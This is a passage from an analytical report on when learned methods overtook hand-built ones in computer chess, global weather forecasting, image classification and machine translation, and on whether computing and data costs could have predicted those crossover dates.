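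The engines also used different hardware. Leela's large network needs a huge number of multiplications for each position, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. Stockfish examines far more positions with much less arithmetic for each, which suits ordinary processors. Tournament organisers have to decide which graphics card is a fair match for a given number of ordinary processors, and a more powerful card favours Leela. The choice between two consumer cards made a difference of 100 points by drmrboss's estimate, equivalent to 1.7 years at the rate the gap was closing in late summer 2018.

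A learned chess engine was ahead on DeepMind's own machines by December 2017. A learned engine first won the TCEC tournament, which provided graphics cards, in spring 2019. Hand-written evaluation stayed ahead on computers without a graphics card until summer 2020. Spring 2019 is the best candidate for the crossover if that means the first public win. The more usual date, 2020, is when learned evaluation took the lead on the computers most people owned, and it has kept that lead since.

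### A network small enough for an ordinary processor

The 2020 switch came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Shogi programmers had developed NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", which is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square. The first layer adds up a list of learned numbers for each piece on the board, and a typical move changes only one or two of those pieces. If a piece moves from square $a$ to square $b$, the program can update the old total $h$ without adding everything again:

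$$h' = h - w_a + w_b,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the learned numbers for that piece on each square. A king's move takes more work, because the network describes the other pieces in relation to the king. The developers trained the network on millions of positions that a moderately deep search had already scored, so it learned to estimate at a glance what the search would find.

Hisayori Noda, known as Nodchip, brought NNUE to Stockfish in 2019, according to Chessprogramming wiki (2023), working in a separate copy of the program. *Evolution of a Chess Fish* recounts that this copy was not stronger than regular Stockfish at first, but was close enough that others tried to improve it, and within a month or two it was much stronger. Bourlard had complained that speech researchers rejected any idea that initially raised the error rate. Fishtest similarly rejects changes that don't pass its tests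 of playing strength, so it helped that Stockfish's code was open and Noda could develop the network elsewhere.

By 16 July 2020 testers were reporting that the version of Stockfish with a neural network beat the old one. Stockfish's developers added the network to the main program on 6 August, so the reports gave the public about three weeks' notice. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the test results. In 60,000 fast games on a single processor core, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of 93 Elo points. With eight processor threads and twice as much time, the lead was 89 points. According to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the network roughly halved the number of positions the engine could examine per second. Its evaluations therefore had to be accurate enough to make up for a shallower search.

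This comparison of learned and hand-written methods is unusually clean because both versions used the same search on the same processors. The full release, Stockfish 12, followed on 2 September. In the index above, it gains 168 points over version 11 in the fastest games but only 90 in the slowest, perhaps because a longer search corrects more of the old evaluation's mistakes. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that the new version performed about as well as Leela in Chess.com's tests.

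The hand-written evaluation remained useful at first. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the engine gained about 20 points from a change in August 2020 that made it use the network only when the two sides had fairly equal pieces, and the faster hand-written evaluation otherwise. But the network kept improving, partly through training on Leela's data. According to *SF wiki exploration*, the hand-written evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network by August 2023, when the developers deleted it. The gap had grown by about 50 points a year since the network was adopted. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without the hand-written evaluation. The engine still chose its moves by alpha-beta search, the part that had enabled chess programs to beat Kasparov.

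## Weather forecasting, 2018 to 2026

The hand-engineered method in weather forecasting is a simulation that applies the laws of physics to the atmosphere. Learned models first beat the best of these simulations in late 2022, less than two years after a group of researchers wrote that replacing them would take "a number of fundamental breakthroughs". Meteorologists had scored the simulations' forecasts every day for decades, so an observer had an unusually good trend line for them but almost none for learned models.

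### From observations to a forecast

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, describe how weather services produce a forecast. In outline, they:

1. Collect observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft.
2. Combine these with the previous short forecast to estimate the present state of the whole atmosphere. This step is called data assimilation, and its result is the *analysis*.
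3. Divide the atmosphere into cells, and use the equations for motion, mass and heat to calculate how each cell changes over a short time step.
4. Add the effects of clouds, friction and other processes too small for the cells to show, then repeat the calculation for the next time step.

By 2015 the calculation covered about half a billion points at every step. Services also run it many times from slightly different starting states. The resulting set of forecasts, called an *ensemble*, shows how uncertain the outlook is.

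The usual test of a forecast is the height of the 500 hPa surface. Air pressure falls with altitude, and somewhere above 5 kilometres it reaches 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. The height at which this happens varies from place to place, and a map of it shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather. If $f_i$ is the forecast height at grid point $i$ and $a_i$ is the height in the later analysis, the root-mean-square error is

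$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i - a_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the cosine of the latitude, because the cells of an ordinary latitude–longitude grid get smaller towards the poles.

The longest records use a related score, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal. Bauer and his co-authors count a forecast as useful above 60% and highly accurate above 80%. Forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) gives the same rate. By then, forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leading forecasting centre, stayed above 80% for about seven days.

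### From a 6° grid to a win

Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF published an early trial of a learned global forecast in 2018. *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*, a 2020 slide deck, describes a simple test of this kind. The test used more than 65,000 maps of the 500 hPa surface from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The researchers reduced each map to 60 by 31 points, about 6° apart, and trained a neural network to predict the change from one hour to the next.

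*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) gave researchers their first common test, a shared dataset with baseline scores. Stephan Rasp and Nils Thuerey then entered a network with a 5.6° grid. The Technical University of Munich reports errors for this network that convert to about 27 metres in the height of the 500 hPa surface at three days and 51 metres at five. That was at least as good as a full physics model on a similar grid, but clearly worse than the forecasts ECMWF issued. Jonathan Weyn, Dale Durran and Rich Caruana had used a finer 1.9° grid in 2020, and *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* (Durran, 2021) presented a version at 1.4°. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) concludes that the early coarse models "did not come close" to the skill of current physics models.

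The gap narrowed sharply in February 2022. *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) described a network that took in six variables, such as temperature and wind, at 13 pressure levels on a 1° grid. These inputs came to about 5 million numbers, 50 to 2,000 times as many as earlier learned models predicted. The network predicted the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then used its output as the next input, so a five-day forecast took 20 steps and ran in less than a second. On weather from 2020, it was generally more accurate than the US weather service's physics model but less accurate than ECMWF's.

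Keisler gave several reasons for caution. He made his forecasts after the fact, whereas the weather services made theirs in real time. His starting data could contain information from up to 12 hours after the forecast's start time, so he subtracted six hours from each forecast's lead time when scoring it. He also scored all the forecasts on a coarse grid, which hides the fine detail that physics models provide.

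Huawei published Pangu-Weather in November 2022, and Google DeepMind published *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) in December. Both teams reported lower errors than ECMWF's physics model.

| Learned model | Published | Grid | Compared with physics models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueben and Bauer | 2018 | 6° | Early trial |
| Weyn and colleagues | 2020 | 1.9° | Far behind |
| Rasp and Thuerey | 2020 | 5.6° | Level on a similar grid, clearly behind ECMWF |
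| Durran's group | 2021 | 1.4° | Still behind |
| Keisler | February 2022 | 1° | Mostly ahead of the US model, behind ECMWF |
| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | 0.25° | Ahead of ECMWF |
| GraphCast | December 2022 | 0.25° | Ahead of ECMWF |

The crossover therefore came in November 2022 on the researchers' own tests. A shared test supported this in August 2023, when Google Research (2023) reported that several learned models had lower errors than the best physics models across a range of variables and regions. Google was partly judging its own work, but ECMWF had helped to choose the scores. The comparison was still not quite like for like, because Google Research's *Headline scorecards (2020)* compare each type of forecast with the kind of data it starts from, which is ECMWF's own analysis for ECMWF's physics forecasts and ERA5 for the learned forecasts.

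### Hindcasts from 2020, 2021 and early 2022

ECMWF, the incumbent, gained a day of forecast range per decade. The error of Rasp and Thuerey's network grew by about 12 metres for each extra day between day three and day five. If ECMWF's error grew at a similar rate, its error at a fixed range fell by about 1.2 metres a year.

The crossing-date formula also needs the challenger's yearly gain, which was much harder to estimate. A challenger that gained 5 metres a year would close each 10 metres of the gap in 2.6 years, while one that gained 2 metres a year would take 12.5 years. The early learned models used different grids, variables and test years, so comparing them could not establish which rate was nearer the truth.

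Grid spacing is a rough substitute. A learned model had matched a physics model on a similar grid, so an observer might have expected learned models to catch up with ECMWF once their grids were as fine as its own, about 0.1°. Rasp and Thuerey (2020) used similar reasoning in experiments to estimate how skilful learned models might become at higher resolution. The table is based on the assumption that the spacing keeps halving at its average rate since the 6° trial of 2018.

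| Hindcast made | Latest grid | Time to halve the spacing | Expected crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 1.9° | 1.2 years | 2025 |
| End of 2021 | 1.4° | 1.4 years | 2026 |
| February 2022 | 1° (Keisler) | 1.5 years | 2027 |

The expected date moves a year later each year, even though the real event was getting closer. It also depends heavily on which model represents the learned methods. Rasp and Thuerey's model had a grid hardly finer than the one from 2018, so using it for the 2020 hindcast delays the predicted crossover by more than a century. Nvidia's FourCastNet, also published in February 2022, already had a 0.25° grid. Using it in place of Keisler's model gives 2023, which is nearly right, but despite its finer grid, FourCastNet was still less accurate than ECMWF's forecasts of the 500 hPa surface at medium range.

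The rule failed because learned models did not need such fine grids. Keisler's model used cells about ten times as wide as those of the leading physics models, and time steps about 100 times as long. A physics model needs small cells and short steps to solve its equations accurately. A learned model can learn the average effect of what happens inside a cell from past weather, so matching a physics model at 5.6° did not mean that a learned model would only match a physics model at 1°.

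Keisler's result was a much better guide than any of these lines. Working alone, he had come close to ECMWF with a network that took 5.5 days to train on a single graphics processor, for about $370. He listed a 0.25° grid among the obvious next steps. A reader could reasonably have guessed that a large company would overtake ECMWF within a year or two, and Pangu-Weather did so nine months later. Its training used 192 graphics processors for 16 days, according to Google Research. That is about 560 times as many processor-days as Keisler's network needed, though on an older type of chip.

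### What specialists expected in 2021

The best-known assessment before the switch is *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, which Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues published in February 2021. They thought it "not inconceivable" that physics models would one day become obsolete, but described research on learned forecasts as still in its infancy. They concluded that whether learning would replace most or all of the current systems "cannot be answered at this point".

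Schultz and his colleagues asked whether a network could replace the whole process, from raw observations to the finished forecast. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast did something easier, beating the physics model without replacing the analysis. The caution Schultz and his colleagues expressed about full replacement was therefore reasonable, and it would be unfair to count it as a failed forecast of the crossover.

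However, some of their more specific expectations were relevant to the crossover, and these proved inaccurate. They thought neural networks would be better suited to learning the whole forecasting process than to replacing only the physics model, with its grid and time steps. A year later, Keisler kept the grid and time steps and came close to ECMWF's accuracy. They expected success to depend on building physical laws into the networks, but Keisler's network had no rule for conserving mass or energy and still produced stable forecasts for about six days. They also expected a complete system to consist of several networks, each trained for a small set of forecasts, but GraphCast predicts hundreds of variables with a single network.

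The article's list of obstacles has held up better. Extreme events are rare, so a network has few examples to learn from. In Germany, for instance, any one place had fewer than ten episodes of rain heavier than 25 millimetres an hour in a decade. Schultz and his colleagues also found published studies in which networks were tested on data that overlapped with the training data, which inflated the results, so a sceptic in 2021 had good reason to discount impressive scores.

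The ten-year roadmap for machine learning that ECMWF published in January 2021 shows what the incumbent's developers expected. It set out 13 milestones up to 2025 and a vision for 2031. None of the milestones was a learned model that could make forecasts by itself. The one for 2025 was to have at least two learned components speeding up parts of the physics model. An appendix lists 25 research projects, and only one, the work begun by Dueben and Bauer, used neural networks to make the forecast itself. Its next step was to explore a different kind of grid.

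The roadmap set no scientific milestones because "it would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs". That was a sensible reason not to give a date, but the plan still had to allocate money and staff, and it allocated them mainly to improving the existing system. Lack of information can't explain this, because Dueben, the roadmap's first author, had helped to create WeatherBench. *The next 10 years of machine learning at ECMWF*, his presentation of the plan, described the work as "only at the beginning".

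Durran's group became more confident as the evidence improved. In the title of his autumn 2021 talk, Durran asked whether deep learning could replace current models. By April 2022, replacement had become the stated goal in the title of Durran, Weyn and colleagues (2022), *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction* (NWP is numerical weather prediction, the physics method). But none of these researchers gave a year, and nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of the crossover before it happened.

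### Why smooth forecasts score well

The date of the crossover depends partly on the usual score, root-mean-square error (RMSE), which a forecaster can lower by averaging the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will lower the 500 hPa surface by 100 metres at one of two places, with equal probability. A forecaster who picks one place is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 100 metres at both places, for an RMSE of 71 metres. One who forecasts a dip of 50 metres at both places is always wrong by 50 metres at each, for an RMSE of 50 metres, even though that forecast describes weather that cannot occur.

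Most early learned models were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards hedging between possible outcomes. Keisler noticed that his forecasts became smoother as they ran further ahead. A physics model has to produce one possible sequence of weather, so scores based on squared error put it at a disadvantage. Averaging ECMWF's ensemble also smooths the forecast. *WeatherBench 2* notes that the average is not a realistic forecast but often does very well on scores meant for single forecasts. Part of the learned models' lead in 2022 may therefore have come from smoothing.

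A score for ensembles largely removes the smooth forecast's advantage. One such score is the average distance of two forecasts from the truth minus half the distance between them, and lower is better. If two forecasters in the storm example each pick a place at random, their realistic forecasts have an expected score of 25 metres at each place, better than the 50 metres for two copies of the smooth forecast. ECMWF trained its learned ensemble with a score of this type, the continuous ranked probability score.

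ECMWF (2025) reports that this learned ensemble beats the best physics models on many measures, by up to 20% for surface temperature. Smoothing may have inflated learned models' scores when they overtook physics models on single forecasts in 2022, but it cannot easily explain the ensemble result, because that test rewards realistic ensembles. Learned models had overtaken physics models on that test too by 2025 at the latest.

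### Learned models in daily operation

ECMWF began running its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), four times a day in October 2023, less than three years after publishing a plan that did not include one. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the model became operational on 25 February 2025, 27 months after Pangu-Weather appeared. ECMWF released a new version in August to correct a fault in the model's precipitation forecasts. According to ECMWF's summary of the changes, machine learning also has a growing role in its strategy for 2025 to 2034, which its governing council approved in December 2024.

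The learned ensemble of 51 forecasts went into operation on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) introduced it as a system to run "side by side" with the physics model, not as a replacement. The second versions of both learned systems started on 12 May 2026, and ECMWF stopped running the outside models it had been testing, including GraphCast and FourCastNet. According to ECMWF's list of new features, the ensemble now produces 15-day forecasts four times a day and tracks tropical cyclones.

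Newer versions of the learned systems forecast variables that the first versions left out. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in forecast wave height are about 10% lower than the physics model's, and that snow-cover forecasts are generally closer to observations. In the lower stratosphere, version 2 of the single-forecast system gained three days of skill over version 1. A gain of that size would take about 30 years at the physics model's historical pace, though it was so large partly because the first version covered little of the stratosphere.

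Physics models keep some advantages. They run on finer grids, which matters for local weather, and their equations still apply in conditions that no one has recorded. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning*, warn that learned models have limited ability to extrapolate to or beyond the edge of their training data and may produce physically impossible forecasts. Record-breaking heat and rain are the obvious concern, because the training data contain nothing as extreme. A model can score well on average and still forecast such events badly, since very few of the days in the average are extreme.

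Realism and accuracy can also improve separately. Version 2 corrected the rising and sinking of air in the tropics, which had been too strong at the top of the atmosphere, but Clare and her colleagues found that this did not lead directly to better scores. The physics model also continues to improve. ECMWF (2026) plans its next upgrade for the second quarter of 2027 and is considering scientific improvements for the version after that.

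### Learning from the incumbent's data

One objection to calling this a crossover is that the learned models depend on the physics-based method they are supposed to have beaten. ECMWF produces ERA5 by data assimilation, which uses a physics model to fill in the places and times that the instruments missed. According to ECMWF, the learned ensemble was trained on ERA5 for 1979 to 2017 and on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2023. In daily use, AIFS also starts each forecast from the analysis made with the physics model.

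The objection is right about the system as a whole, but the result still holds for the forecasting step. When AIFS and the physics model start from the same analysis, the comparison tests which of them predicts better from there. ERA5 is repeatedly corrected with observations, so a network trained on it can learn how the atmosphere departs from the physics model's predictions instead of just copying them. A network trained only on physics forecasts cannot learn where those forecasts are wrong. Keisler trained one on 712 US forecasts and called it essentially an emulator. It was useful for speed, and in one case it anticipated a change in the official forecast 22 minutes before publication.

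The chess engine Stockfish made a similar switch, training its neural network on positions that its existing search had scored. In both fields, the old method supplied training data for its successor, and part of the old system stayed in use. The weather models still count as challengers because their lead comes from the learned part.

However, this dependence means that improving the physics system can make the learned model temporarily worse, which the crossing-date formula does not allow for. When ECMWF prepared a major upgrade of its physics system for 2026, the new analysis differed enough from the old one to raise the first AIFS version's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%. The developers had to retrain the model on samples of the new analysis, and a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic.

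Researchers have begun to work on the rest of the process. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, published in 2025, takes up a goal that Schultz and his colleagues had discussed four years earlier, a learned system that turns observations into forecasts without a physics model. Such a system would still depend indirectly on a physics model if it trained on ERA5. Avoiding that dependence would require learning directly from observations, which ECMWF's 2021 roadmap called difficult because observations are sparse, irregular and uncertain.

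## Whether the cost of computing and data sets the date

Keisler trained a network for about $370 that came close to the best weather model, so the price of computing is very unlikely to have stopped others from doing the same a few years earlier. Price may have mattered more in other fields. If learned methods win soon after ordinary teams can afford the computing and data they need, the date of the crossover could be forecast by extrapolating prices, which have longer records than most benchmarks. According to AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, people often extrapolate prices to estimate when the hardware for an artificial mind might become cheap.

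The *affordability threshold* is the date at which the computing or data a learned method needs comes within an ordinary team's budget. To find it for computing, take the number of operations in the winning system's training run, $C$, and divide by the number of operations a dollar bought in year $t$, $p(t)$. The threshold is the first year in which this bill fits the budget $B$:

$$\frac{C}{p(t)} \le B.$$

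If the bill is $M$ today and prices fall tenfold every $Y$ years, a team with budget $B$ can afford it in $Y \log_{10}(M/B)$ years. A team with ten times the budget can afford it $Y$ years sooner. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts $Y$ between 4 years, the average over the previous quarter-century, and 12 years, the more recent rate. Grace (2017) had found the slower rate in two sources that she considered imperfect. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a larger study of 470 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021, gives 8.2 years.

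The method is weak as a forecast because nobody knows $C$ until a learned system has won, but it can still show whether affordability explains the dates.

### AlexNet's computing bill

Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards in five to six days. OpenAI estimates the computation at 3.1 teraflop/s-days. One teraflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a trillion operations a second for a day, so the total is about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Programs seldom use a machine's full speed, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest assuming 40% of it for networks that don't process language. Training AlexNet in a week then takes a machine with a rated speed of

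$$\frac{3.1}{0.4 \times 7} \approx 1.1\ \text{teraflop/s}.$$

The table multiplies this by the prices in AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs*, adjusted to 2013 dollars. A gigaflop/s is a thousandth of a teraflop/s.

| Date | Price per gigaflop/s | Machine that trains AlexNet in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $42,000 | $46.5 million |
| May 2000 | $836 | $930,000 |
| August 2003 | $100 | $110,000 |
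| August 2007 | $52 | $58,000 |
| March 2011 | $1.80 | $2,000 |
| August 2012 | $0.73 | $800 |

A budget of $1 million was enough in spring 2000. Interpolating between the rows gives early 2004 for $100,000, mid-2009 for $10,000 and spring 2012 for $1,000. The last date is about six months before AlexNet won the contest, but only the outcome suggests that $1,000 is the right budget. Cireşan's group already had suitable hardware in January 2011.

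The prices are rough. AI Impacts calls the list "not necessarily credible" and had trouble verifying at least one of the few entries it checked. Some figures are based on advertised speeds and others on measured ones. The August 2012 price is for double-precision arithmetic, which is more precise than a neural network needs. In single precision, the same $3,000 computer was four times as fast, which lowers the last figure in the table to about $200.

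The estimate of $C$ is uncertain too. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that two ways of estimating the computing used in the same training run could give results that differ by a factor of two. Doubling $C$ delays the threshold by 1.2 to 3.6 years on Carey's range. These estimates also cover only the final run. A team that needs 20 trial runs of the same size to find a good design has to buy 20 times as much computing or wait 20 weeks.

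The price per operation doesn't account for memory, which a team could run out of even with enough computing power. According to *Image-based Indian Sign Language Recognition* (2023), a review that covers AlexNet, graphics cards of the time had only 3 gigabytes of memory, and splitting the network between two cards made a larger network possible.

### A hindcast from 2007

Suppose that in August 2007 an observer had known how much computation AlexNet would need. The machine needed to supply it cost $58,000. If prices fell tenfold every 4 years, the machine would cost $10,000 in 2010 and $1,000 in 2014. If they fell tenfold every 12 years, it would reach those prices in 2016 and 2028. The observer could therefore have justified any year from 2010 to 2028, depending on the assumed budget and rate of price decline.

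Prices fell much faster than either rate, by a factor of 29 in the three and a half years to March 2011. The main reason is probably that the list moves from ordinary processors to hardware made for video games. Epoch AI points out that CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its graphics processors, did not exist until 2007. So the price per operation dropped for neural networks when their users switched to a different kind of chip, and a trend line through the prices of ordinary processors could not have shown that drop.

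An attentive observer could have predicted the change from two papers that Sevilla and his colleagues cite. One, from 2005, explained how useful graphics processors could be for large-scale machine learning, and the other, from 2006, described training convolutional networks on them. Those papers would have been more useful than the general price of computing for predicting the price of training a network in 2011.

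### Google's translation system

The same calculation gives a much wider range of dates for machine translation. OpenAI estimates that the version of Google's 2016 system benchmarked on English to French took 1,620 teraflop/s-days to train, about 520 times as much as AlexNet. The systems behind Google's product may have needed more. Training the benchmark version in a week takes about 580 teraflop/s. At the prices in AI Impacts' list, that would have cost about $1 million in March 2011, $46,000 in January 2015 and $17,000 in October 2017, not including the cost of connecting the processors.

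| Budget | AlexNet | Google's translation system |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2000 | 2011 |
| $100,000 | 2004 | 2013 |
| $10,000 | 2009 | 2018 to 2020 |
| $1,000 | 2012 | 2022 to 2032 |

The last two dates for Google's system come from extending the list beyond October 2017 at Carey's two rates. The $1,000 budget, which worked well for AlexNet, puts the translation switch at least six years too late. The $1 million budget puts it five years too early, in 2011, and Google could certainly have spent more than that. But the design was not available in 2011, because Bahdanau and his colleagues did not publish attention until 2014, so for a company of Google's size the date depended on when somebody worked out what to build.

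A forecaster can't assume a fixed budget, because budgets began to grow. Sevilla and his colleagues estimated the training computation of more than 100 well-known systems. Until 2010 it doubled about every 21 months, roughly as fast as hardware improved, so a fixed budget would have been a fair assumption. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months, growing by a factor of 4.3 a year. Epoch AI's price trend accounts for a factor of only 1.3 a year. The remaining factor of more than 3 had to come from spending more, training for longer or using the hardware better. A forecaster who relied on the stable budgets of earlier decades would have been wrong from the start of the period that mattered.

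Sevilla and his colleagues also find a separate group of very large systems, built by big companies, that starts with AlphaGo in late 2015. They admit they chose its members partly by eye. If the group is real, an "ordinary team" was by then no longer a good guide to who would win.

### ImageNet's photographs

Image classification also required a certain amount of data. According to a history of ImageNet by Pinecone, a database company, Fei-Fei Li noticed around 2006 that vision researchers were concentrating on models and neglecting data. Her team then paid people online to label photographs, and the first ImageNet contest followed in 2010.

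The cost of the labelling is harder to establish than the dates. If three people had checked each of the 1.28 million training photographs for a cent apiece, the bill would have been about $38,000, and the team also had to pay for checking pictures it then rejected. These rates are assumed, but they suggest that the labels cost far more than the computer in 2012. The organisers gave the labelled photographs away, so each contestant had to pay only for the computer. The data became affordable to everyone at once, which a gradual price trend would not have predicted.

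A network needs both computing and data, so the date should depend on which became affordable later. A team with $10,000 could afford enough computing in 2009 and enough photographs in 2010, but the crossover came in 2012. These thresholds are more useful here for estimating the earliest plausible date, since a network might have won narrowly in 2011, and nobody had the photographs to train one before 2010.

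The two thresholds are also connected, because a larger data set may let the learned method win but also raises the cost of computing. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large* (2016) notes that training time grows in proportion to the number of examples if the number of passes through them stays the same. Training AlexNet takes a week on one newer graphics card, so a data set six times the size of ImageNet would take six weeks.

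### How much text a neural translator needed

Koehn and Knowles (2017) measured the data threshold for translation directly. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, they trained neural and phrase-based English-to-Spanish systems on the same text, starting with 1/1,024 of it and doubling the amount each time. The table gives three of the results.

| Words of translated text | Phrase-based (BLEU) | Neural (BLEU) |
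|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system was therefore ahead at 24 million words. A caption in the same paper gives the crossing as about 15 million, presumably estimated from two points on the graph. Both figures are for a phrase-based system that learned what good Spanish looks like only from the translated text. In practice, phrase-based systems also used large amounts of untranslated text. With 2 billion words of it, the phrase-based score on the full data rises to 30.4, only 0.7 points behind the neural one. This is probably why Sennrich and Zhang later interpreted the same graph as showing a threshold above 100 million words.

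For some languages, 24 million words of text were available before anyone tried neural translation. In 1993, the IBM group had about 1.8 million pairs of English and French sentences, or around 36 million words at 20 words a sentence. If the English–Spanish threshold applied to French, the data would have been sufficient 23 years before the switch. So when the Spanish groups tried neural translation in 1997, there was enough text for a serious attempt but not enough computing power. At 1997 prices, a machine that could train Google's 2016 system in a week would have cost about $24 billion.

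A word count also doesn't measure what the text is about. Koehn and Knowles trained German-to-English systems on five collections and tested each system on the kind of text it was trained on.

| Text | Million words | Phrase-based (BLEU) | Neural (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0 | 39.8 | 42.1 |
| Koran | 9.8 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Medicine | 14.3 | 43.5 | 39.4 |
| Law | 18.1 | 34.4 | 31.1 |
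| Film subtitles | 114.4 | 22.1 | 25.9 |

Four of the five collections fit a threshold of about 24 million words. The exception is the smallest, software, where the neural system won with 3 million. The systems did much worse on kinds of text they were not trained on, and the neural ones usually got worse by more. A neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9 on legal text, against 10.2 for the phrase-based one. A forecaster could not assume that 36 million words of parliamentary debate would be as useful as 36 million words of news.

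### Thresholds that fall

The strongest objection to all these calculations is that the amount of data or computing a method needs changes. In 2017, neural translation seemed clearly unsuitable for languages with little translated text. In *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages*, Östling and Tiedemann (2017) designed a network that gave acceptable translations after training on only 70,000 words and punctuation marks, but they still concluded that the older statistical method was the best choice for such languages.

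Two years later Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the networks had done badly because researchers were using settings meant for large collections. They trained German-to-English systems on transcribed talks, with these BLEU scores:

| Words of translated text | Phrase-based | Neural, usual settings | Neural, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
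| 100,000 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| 3.2 million | 26.6 | 25.7 | 32.8 |

The neural system with the usual settings was still behind the phrase-based one at 3.2 million words, as Koehn and Knowles would have expected. The adapted settings put it ahead at 100,000 words, less than a two-hundredth of the 24 million in the earlier experiment. The ratio is approximate because the languages and texts were different, and the lead at 100,000 words is small. But the adapted system also beat the phrase-based one at translating Korean into English, by 10.4 to 6.6.

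The most effective changes for small collections were simple. Splitting words into pieces from a much smaller vocabulary added 4.9 points, and heavier use of dropout, including on whole words, added 3.4. Dropout had been public since 2012. The 2017 data threshold therefore partly reflected how little effort researchers had put into training networks on small collections.

The computation needed to reach a given accuracy has also fallen. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, then counted the operations. By 2019 the most efficient classifier needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half as many operations. Over the seven years from AlexNet's appearance in 2012, Moore's law, under which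 the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, implies an 11-fold improvement in hardware. Together, the two improvements would have made AlexNet's result about 480 times cheaper.

The factor of 44 depends on some details of the comparison. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Adjusting how fast the newer networks learned early in training often changed the result by a factor of two to four. Still, the computation needed clearly fell, and it fell faster in translation. OpenAI estimates that in 2017 a new design, the Transformer, beat a 2014 translation network with 61 times less computation and matched Google's 2016 system with 9 times less.

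If the computing needed for a given result fell steadily, a forecaster could add that rate to the formula. Halving every 16 months is a tenfold fall every 4.4 years. Combined with Carey's range for prices, this makes the total cost fall tenfold every 2.1 to 3.2 years, instead of every 4 to 12 from prices alone, so mistakes about the budget shift the forecast date less. But Hernandez and Brown could measure the 16-month rate only after AlexNet had set the target. They suggest that, before a capability first appears, algorithmic breakthroughs may reduce the computing it needs from "totally infeasible" to merely high. Running the trend backwards from 2012 would give a figure for the computing needed to match AlexNet's accuracy in 2005, but nobody in 2005 knew how to reach that accuracy with any amount of computing.

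Falling requirements also make the price of an operation a poor substitute for the price of a result. Hernandez and Brown report that, in one competition, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. A result can also become more expensive while the unit price falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of language models, measures the cost of completing a whole benchmark because some newer models cost less for each piece of text but produce much more of it.

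### Old algorithms and new data sets

Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* that data sets matter more than algorithms. The essay lists six well-known advances, with the ages of the algorithm and the data set behind each.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
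| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies photographs | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

At the time of the breakthroughs, the algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the data sets were less than three. Wissner-Gross suggests that data may have been the limiting factor. If he is right, a forecaster should watch for new data sets and expect a breakthrough within a few years of each.

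Six cases are very few, and all are successes. A fair test would include data sets that led to no such success, such as Caltech 101, on which convolutional networks did badly. Some of the cases are also doubtful. Speech recognition was far below human level in 1994, as the 1995 telephone test showed, and Deep Blue's collection of grandmaster games was hardly the main reason it won.

The algorithms' ages depend heavily on what counts as the algorithm. Wissner-Gross dates GoogLeNet's from the first convolutional networks, 25 years earlier. But AlexNet also relied on dropout, which was new in 2012, when the ImageNet photographs were already two years old. Dated from dropout, AlexNet's algorithm was newer than its data. Data sets would tend to look young in any case, because researchers make a new one for each new test, so no record on the test can predate it, and they abandon it when scores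 stop improving.

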